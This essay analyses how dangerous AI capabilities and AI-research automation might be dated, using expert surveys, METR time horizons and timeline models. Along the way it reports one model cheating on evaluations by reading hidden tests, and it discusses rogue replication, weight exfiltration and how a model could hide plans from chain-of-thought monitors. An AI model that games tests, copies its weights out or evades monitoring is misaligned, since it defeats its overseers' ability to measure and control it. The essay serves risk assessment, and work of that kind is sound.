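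These numbers are hard to compare with other forecasts of disaster, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. Forecasting tournaments have estimated a 0.01 to 0.35% chance by 2030, but for a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. Two experts could also give the same percentage for very different events if one was thinking of money and the other of deaths.

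The form of the question may have raised the numbers too. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what would happen, who spread the points evenly, would put 20% on catastrophe. The same person would have a different default if asked only for the probability of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that framing may have influenced the answers, but they don't test this explanation. Even with pragmatic measures, experts gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe to all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups.

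The study also didn't ask what AI would have to be able to do. A high number for dangerous capabilities could mean that an expert thinks a modest level is enough, or expects a very high level by 2030. To tell which, an analyst has to fix the level first and ask about the date separately. The answer doesn't have to be a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that policymakers also use other ways of expressing uncertainty. For a capability requirement, a panel could compare pairs of levels or describe the weakest AI that would worry its members.

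### Who is on the panel, and how to score it

A small panel's results depend heavily on who happens to be on it. If the eight experts in METR's pilot had been a random sample of everyone with their background, there would be about a 93% chance that the median for that whole group lay between the second-lowest and second-highest of their eight answers. That range may be huge, since METR reports that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. METR warns that some of its averages are fragile as a result.

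METR says that its eight participants don't represent AI experts in general, and people who spend their time forecasting AI have usually decided that AI is important. A larger panel reduces the effect of chance but not of selection. In the MIT study, Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and only a fifth of those people completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so some risks had as few as 34 raters, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. Leaving specialists out is also a problem, because a generalist may know nothing about the step that stops most attacks.

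An organizer can't decide which experts to trust by comparing their old forecasts of a catastrophe with what happened, because no such catastrophe has ever occurred. If a panel says 5% and nothing happens, that is hardly evidence against its forecast. Agreement between panels doesn't solve the problem, since they can share a mistake. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers more directly by sending him twelve probabilities for steps of a cyberattack, three of them deliberately falsified. He objected to all three. This suggests that he read carefully and knew the subject, but he was judging attacks without AI, for which there are past cases.

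Panels can at least make some predictions that can later be scored. The company Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work, and forecasters predicted the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. After they also saw one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates narrowed notably.

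That is one trial, and someone who predicts its results well may not predict an epidemic well. But it gives an organizer some reason to prefer one panelist's judgment to another's. An organizer could test a panel on rogue replication the same way, by asking panelists to predict how often, in a sealed test, the next model will copy its weights, break into a server and install a working copy. Testers could score those answers within months. When the panelists then judged whether the copies would survive, an analyst could give less weight to those who had misjudged the easier steps.

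## Converting a required ability into a length of task

To put a date on a scenario, an analyst has to express the required ability as a value on a scale that testers have used to measure many models over several years. The usual choice is METR's time horizon. For example, a panel may decide that the skill of a criminal hacking group is enough for rogue replication, but an analyst can't plot that skill on a graph of AI progress without first converting it to a value on such a scale.

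### How METR measures a horizon

METR first hires contractors to do each task and times them. They have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

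An agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.82. On this curve, its chance of success is 29% on an eight-hour task and 16% on a 20-hour one.

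The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 workers could each solve one.

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those. METR later estimated that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time stayed within 10% in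 every variation. Such errors therefore matter little for measuring the speed of progress, but they do affect whether an analyst judges that a model has reached a required length, because that depends on the horizon itself.

### The assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR used the horizon to judge whether OpenAI might develop a dangerous system in the next six months. It looked for two *precursor capabilities*, abilities that fall short of catastrophe but that METR thought an AI takeover would be unlikely without. One was the ability to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or to set off very rapid AI improvement in some other way. The other was rogue replication. METR acknowledged that AI might also contribute to a takeover without either capability, for example by sabotaging work inside AI companies.

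METR then estimated how long OpenAI's horizon could become. It resampled its data many times and used each sample to calculate a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound, assuming no exceptional breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

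A model at that bound would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take an engineer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR then had to decide whether such a model could reach either precursor.

METR didn't expect such unreliable agents to make AI research engineers ten times as fast, because people would have to check the agents' work. If engineers need 10% of their old working time to review and correct what an AI writes, they can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly the AI works. A tenfold speedup would therefore require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little review. METR doubted that such agents could manage rogue replication mainly because they would need to be reliable enough to evade investigators. It also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on tests. For example, agents that could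 solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

These arguments are reasonable, but METR didn't state a horizon at which either precursor would become likely, only that 20 hours was too short. That was enough for a judgment about the next six months. A dated forecast requires a specific horizon, and METR's reasoning is as compatible with 25 hours as with 2,000, which are more than six doublings apart.

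### What OpenAI's later models scored

METR has since reported horizons for newer OpenAI models. gentic.news gives the figures for GPT-5.4, and METR (2026) those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Reported | Horizon if cheating counts as failure | Horizon if cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours |
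| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and by that rule its projection held. GPT-5.4 reached less than half of the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for April, and Sol was still below the projection two months later. The true margin was probably larger, because METR measured the later models on a larger set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the projection rose by as much, it would be almost 21 hours.

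But METR's treatment of cheating, which hardly mattered in November 2025, made a very large difference by June. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. When METR discarded the cheating attempts instead of counting them as failures, the horizon was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, mainly because OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

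Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring whether an agent can do honest work. It is less suitable for rogue replication, because an agent that gets into a test's hidden files is using some of the skills it would need to break into a server. An analyst of that scenario should look at the results both with cheating counted as failure and with it counted as success.

The collection of tasks is also close to *saturation*, the point at which a test is too easy to distinguish stronger systems. It has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. So even if METR had said danger begins at 20 hours, it could not have reliably determined whether a model had reached that threshold.

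METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence about the research precursor. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI help probably explained most of the increase. The precursor's factor of ten refers to how fast researchers work, rather than how fast models improve. Researchers who work faster still have to wait for computing power, so their own speedup could be well above 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

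### A requirement with a number

The AI Futures Project does name a required horizon for its milestone, the *Automated Coder*, which is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that reaching this milestone would take an 80% horizon of three years. In early 2026 he cut it to one year, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

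Opus 4.6 was far below the new requirement. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. But the model was useful despite its short horizon, and Kokotajlo inferred from this that a company could manage without engineers sooner than he had thought. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, models will meet a requirement one third as long about six months earlier.

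Lowering the estimate could be a reasonable response to new evidence. The three-year requirement was a guess, because nobody has seen an Automated Coder, and a model that does more of an engineer's job than its time horizon would suggest is a good reason to lower it.

It could also be fitting, which means adjusting a poorly known number until the answer feels right. The update doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 justified one year rather than two years or six months. The model's test score also went into the growth trend, which Kokotajlo revised to be faster in the same update. He counted the same evidence twice if he was impressed by the performance that produced the score, but the evidence was at least partly new if he was impressed by what engineers were doing with the model at work.

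A forecaster can make the difference visible by saying in advance what would raise the requirement as well as what would lower it. For example, Kokotajlo could commit to going back to three years if models reach an 80% horizon of a month and engineers still have to review most of their code. The direction of his change was reasonable, but without such a rule nobody else can judge whether its size was justified.

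In its next update, the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other scales, company revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo set the required uplift at 20 times.

Uplift has a clearer end point than the horizon because it is closer to the definition of the milestone, but its present value is less certain. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 times, with a rough lower bound of 1.04 times based on a METR study. In a survey of Anthropic's employees, the answers averaged 4 times.

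The forecasters found it encouraging that all three scales gave similar dates. With one exception, they had tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but they conceded that their existing views might have biased them subconsciously. Since the same few people chose the requirements on all three scales, the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would have been.

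### From tests to real work

A required horizon is defined by performance on test tasks, but a catastrophe would depend on what an AI can do outside them. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and mostly have answers that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

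Companies can train models more easily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. In METR's November 2026 tests of judgment, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Horizons on checkable tasks may therefore grow quickly while other abilities that a scenario requires improve more slowly.

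Some of the best evidence on the size of the gap comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how often agents completed real research tasks without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

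METR's formula can turn these rates into a rough horizon. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October figures give a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, compared with about 50 minutes in March. Sol's horizon on METR's tests in June was 11.3 hours, about five times the October estimate for OpenAI's agents on real work.

Part of this gap may come from how each organization measures human time. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, whereas METR's contractors see each task for the first time, so a job that takes a researcher three hours might take a contractor a day. The figure of two and a quarter hours would then understate the agents' ability. But the agents could also look better than they are, because researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so some of the improvement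 may come from better delegation.

An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run models. Both are technical work at the same company, so the difference between programming and crime is probably at least as large.

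### Persuasion, money and concealment

METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A scenario that requires persuasion, finance or concealment therefore needs separate measurements of those abilities, and in some cases task length is the wrong thing to measure.

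Task length is a poor measure of difficulty for some kinds of persuasion. A skilled fraudster and an unskilled one might each spend ten minutes on the phone to the same bank clerk, so the length of the call doesn't measure how hard the clerk is to fool. Testers would learn more from the share of people an AI can persuade. Length matters more in a long deception, such as keeping up a false identity for a month, because each message has to be consistent with all the earlier ones.

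The length of task an AI must be able to complete to earn money depends on how it earns it. Doing a hundred two-hour freelance programming jobs requires only a two-hour horizon, and software tests are a fair guide to whether the AI can do them. To run a business, it has to handle suppliers, customers and its own earlier mistakes over several months. The agents that failed at stocking a vending machine had done well on hour-long programming tasks, so a horizon measured on software could badly overestimate an AI's ability to run a business.

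The evidence against carry-over is strongest for concealment. Today's models do much of their hard thinking in a written *chain of thought*, which their developers can monitor. To hide a plan from a monitor that reads this text, a model has to work the plan out without writing it down, or write something misleading. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured a 50% horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 with no written reasoning. This kind of horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The slightly older GPT-5.4 had a software horizon more than a hundred times as long.

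METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment inside Anthropic that supports the same conclusion. A METR researcher, acting in place of an AI, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. If the software had also read the researcher's notes, it would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that doing this would be very hard for current models.

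This obstacle matters most for the first step of rogue replication, when the AI is still on its developer's network. Once a copy is running on a stolen server, no monitor reads its reasoning. It still has to avoid causing suspicious network traffic or unexplained bills, but it can write down its plans at any length.

### A length for the running example

In the running example, we assume that if the model's weights are secret, copying them out would take a skilled insider 40 hours of planning and work. We also assume that the AI can't divide the job, because each part depends on the one before. The example already requires 80% success at this step, so the AI needs an 80% horizon of 40 hours at this kind of work.

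The equivalent horizon on METR's tests depends on how much longer horizons are on tests than on real work. If they are the same, it is also 40 hours. If horizons on tests are five times as long, as in the rough comparison with OpenAI's research tasks, it is 200 hours, or five working weeks. Naam's ratio of 33 at 80% success would make it 1,320 hours, or about eight working months. The lowest and highest figures are five doublings apart. The example uses 200 hours as its central estimate, although the factor of five comes from horizons at 50% success and from research rather than theft.

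The 200-hour requirement doesn't cover keeping copies running for three months. If that work consists of an hour of separate chores each day, METR would count it as 90 one-hour tasks, each of which a model with a 200-hour horizon could easily do. The hard part is achieving a 99.75% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake, and nobody can measure reliability that high with a time horizon. A model could therefore meet the requirement and still expose all its copies in the second week, so the analyst has to estimate the chance of survival separately.

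## Extending trends to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, an analyst can turn a required horizon into a date with one formula:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. In the running example, copying the weights out requires an 80% horizon of 200 hours on METR's tests. Most published trends are for 50% horizons, which METR's original paper found to be four to six times as long. A ratio of four gives a required 50% horizon of 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. If the best models had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in January 2026 (another stipulation), they need

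log₂(800/16) ≈ 5.6 doublings

At four months per doubling, that takes 23 months and gives a date in late 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes 40 months and gives a date in spring 2029.

The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so a requirement ten times higher adds only 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster rate or 23 at the slower one. The 80% requirement ranges from 40 to 1,320 hours because it is uncertain how well tests predict real work. That range spreads the forecast over 20 months at the faster rate or 35 at the slower one.

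The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is another source of error. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was about ten. At that ratio, the requirement would be 2,000 hours, and the date would be five to nine months later. But careless failures on short tasks caused much of the gap between the horizons. When METR counted those failures as successes, the ratio fell to about four.

### How fast horizons have grown

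METR's doubling time depends on which models and tasks go into the calculation. In January 2026, METR remeasured 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks. The last column applies the new doubling times to the running example.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Date for the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | January 2029 |
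| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | January 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | May 2027 |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although most of the models were the same in both estimates. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

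Part of the recent speed-up may come from measuring progress by time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started below four minutes, so the trend since 2023 includes the easier increase. But growth stayed fast afterwards. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

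An unmeasured bias could instead make the trend understate how fast horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once this training takes up a large share of their computing budgets, they can't keep expanding it as quickly.

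The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks of about a working week. A year earlier, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 18 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months to about 43. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the four-month trend was much closer, although METR had changed its tasks again since then.

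The new figures also suggest that the running example started too high. Growth from 16 hours in January with a four-month doubling time would have reached about 100 hours by late November. Starting from 40 hours instead, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, moves the forecast from late 2027 to March 2028. Updating only the growth rate would have moved it in the wrong direction, so an analyst should update the starting point too.

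### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the year in the title was the one Kokotajlo considered most likely, but his median for the rapid acceleration had already moved to 2028. His co-authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

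The timelines model behind the scenario estimated when AI companies would have a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI as productive as a company's whole programming staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's 80% horizon to the level assumed to be required for a superhuman coder, then adjusted for AI speeding up the research. A second version started from when AI would saturate a set of research tasks, then estimated how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder.

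In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of these models. One main target was a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total never exceeds 10T, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months, that date is 40 months away. The table applies this curve and the two steady rates to the running example.

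| Growth from 16 hours in January 2026 | 800 hours required | 8,000 hours required |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| Doubling every four months | Late 2027 | Around the start of 2029 |
| Four months, then 10% less each time | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |

On the last curve, even an AI that could do only one-minute tasks in January 2026 would reach 800-hour tasks by September 2028. titotal objected that the forecast therefore hardly depended on how capable AI already was, and that neither METR's data nor theory justified giving the curve so much weight. METR had compared several curves for models released up to March 2025, including a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite on a fixed date. A plain exponential fitted much better.

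Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, replied for the authors. He defended the idea of faster-than-exponential growth but accepted that the model contained errors. One was in how it estimated the research speed-up from AIs less capable than a superhuman coder. Correcting it made the forecast date about nine months later.

The theoretical argument for the faster curve is that some AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. If that means its horizon is infinite, the trend must bend upward at some point. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the bend will start or how sharp it will be, and the 10% was a guess. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later reported that, with median values for the other parameters, the old horizon-based model gave January 2027 with the faster curve and September 2028 with a plain exponential.

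### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the old model in December 2025. The new one accounts for three possibilities that a straight line leaves out: companies may be unable to keep increasing their computing power and staff as quickly as they have, AI may speed up the research that improves it, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier or harder than the last.

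The modelers now fit the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, and use the fit to estimate how much effective compute would give the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. They then simulate a leading company's computing power, staff and help from AI until it has that much effective compute. They run the simulation many times with different parameter values to get a distribution of dates.

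With Lifland's median parameters, the old horizon-based model reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference:

- About two years came from giving less credit to help from AI. The old model had ignored the fact that software improvements get harder to find. It had also exaggerated the help from intermediate AIs, partly because of a bug.
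- Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year.
- Including the computing power that researchers need for experiments added another.
- New parameter values, mostly for the growth of the horizon, added the last.

Most of the change therefore came from rethinking the model rather than from news about AI. A distribution calculated from the old model would not have included this uncertainty, because varying a model's parameters can't reveal a mistake in its structure. Lifland tries to allow for such mistakes by hand. The new model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly because of possible errors and shortages of training data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

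Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029. When he replaced the faster-than-exponential curve with a plain exponential, the date moved to 2034, but a plain exponential with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030. The disputed curve therefore made much less difference to the date if the recent pace continued.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need.

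### Uplift and revenue as anchors

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, which use horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and the model combines the resulting distributions. The group gave coding uplift the most weight because its end point is clearer. However, horizons are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

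The simple version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. With Kokotajlo's figures of 2 times for current uplift and 20 times for the required uplift, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. He put its doubling time at five months:

5 months × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04 times, his rough lower bound, the excess would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would take 44 months and move the date to spring 2030. A poorly measured starting point can move the date by almost two years.

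The doubling time is also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues used a longer doubling time of about three and a half months because the last survey followed an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower.

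For the revenue method, the group fits the leading company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group then guesses how much a leading company would earn when it reaches the milestone. The method uses real customers' spending, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research.

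The August update barely changed the dates and reported somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the dates sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had attributed perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

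They now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

One new method keeps only the simulations in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027. But the runs are extreme outputs of a model that had just failed to predict the evidence, so they may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Several simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the filtered runs.

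The forecasters' revised dates depend heavily on METR's estimate of the acceleration. METR said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that it wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, and called this the naive extrapolation. The forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but it is much less clear how far they should have gone.

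### A model with eight parameters

In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* offered an eight-parameter alternative to the AI Futures Model, which then had 33. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, found that changing a single parameter could move the larger model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether successive horizon doublings get easier or harder, the same question titotal's critique raised. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate it well from horizons, and left horizons out of his model.

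The simpler model uses two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E])

S is software efficiency, and S′ is how quickly it improves. L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so automating half the work doubles the labor on each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much adding labor and computing power helps, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

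In the second equation, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve (σ) as effective compute, C × S, increases. AI can do half of the research when effective compute reaches E, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. He put the share of the research already automated between 25% and 50%. With the midpoints of his ranges for that share and for v, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold for AI to automate 99% of the research. At 13-fold a year, that takes a little under six years, so this rough calculation gives autumn 2031. The full simulation also allows for AI helping with the research, improvements becoming harder to make and computing power growing more slowly,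 and its median is in 2032.

Even without horizons, it remains uncertain how capability turns into useful work. In this model, that uncertainty is mostly in v, which Kwa also had to guess, but the guesses affect the forecast less. Varying v alone pushes the median past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. The simpler model also assumes no faster-than-exponential horizon growth and no full automation, so its date doesn't rely on the features of the larger model that critics trust least.

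Kwa suspected that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His model only weakly supports that claim, because it borrows much of its structure from the AI Futures Model. He also thought testing his model on earlier data probably wasn't feasible, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Past forecasts and what happened

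The fastest forecasts for 2025 overestimated AI progress. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), there were fairly strong arguments before that summer for very rapid progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which reported the 80% figure, noted that *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached only 30 minutes.

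Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast AI would progress. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, and Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown problems. By April, both had moved their dates earlier again. In November, the AI Futures Project's model underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic.

Forecasts based on computing power have a longer record. Between the late 1980s and about 2000, several people estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both arrived at dates in the late 2020s for human-level AI. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted 2010, but in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In 2020 Cotra estimated the computation needed to train something like a human brain, and put the median date for AI as transformative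 as the Industrial Revolution at 2050. According to the AI Futures Project, a later model of the same kind originally gave 2040, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than expected, and updating the model with the actual progress gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Most of these forecasts can't be fully scored yet.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. By July they revised this to 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-center construction, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

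That was a good objection, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. But in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI-driven acceleration had moved five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If both estimates are roughly right, uplift rose extraordinarily fast in less than a year, but the first may have been too low or the second too high. A forecaster who had used the overall grade to predict research acceleration would have missed it, because the grade averaged this measure, the most important one, with the others.

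### When the benchmark is saturated

When a test is saturated, the trend formula lacks a reliable starting point. In the running example, the ends of Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval, about 5 and 66 hours, give dates 15 months apart with a four-month doubling time and 26 months apart with a seven-month one. A tenfold error in the requirement would shift the date by slightly less. Understanding AI quotes METR researcher David Rein on the recent figures: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

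The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. METR's November 2026 update added some that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points to MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing programs. On that test in April, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. But for month-long tasks, either people must spend months doing them or researchers must guess how long they would take. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have practically given up measuring horizons by 2027 because of the cost, just when forecasters most needed to know whether growth was accelerating.

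Testers can also measure how much more a new model helps people than an old one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of test is harder to saturate, because participants can usually make a program a little faster. Repeating it with each new model would produce a trend, although the pilot covered only one task and didn't compare either model with working without AI.

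Tasks from real jobs provide another check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so such tests can still measure improvement among the strongest models. The index can also help date a forecast, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. An analyst who switches to the index still has to work out what score the scenario requires.

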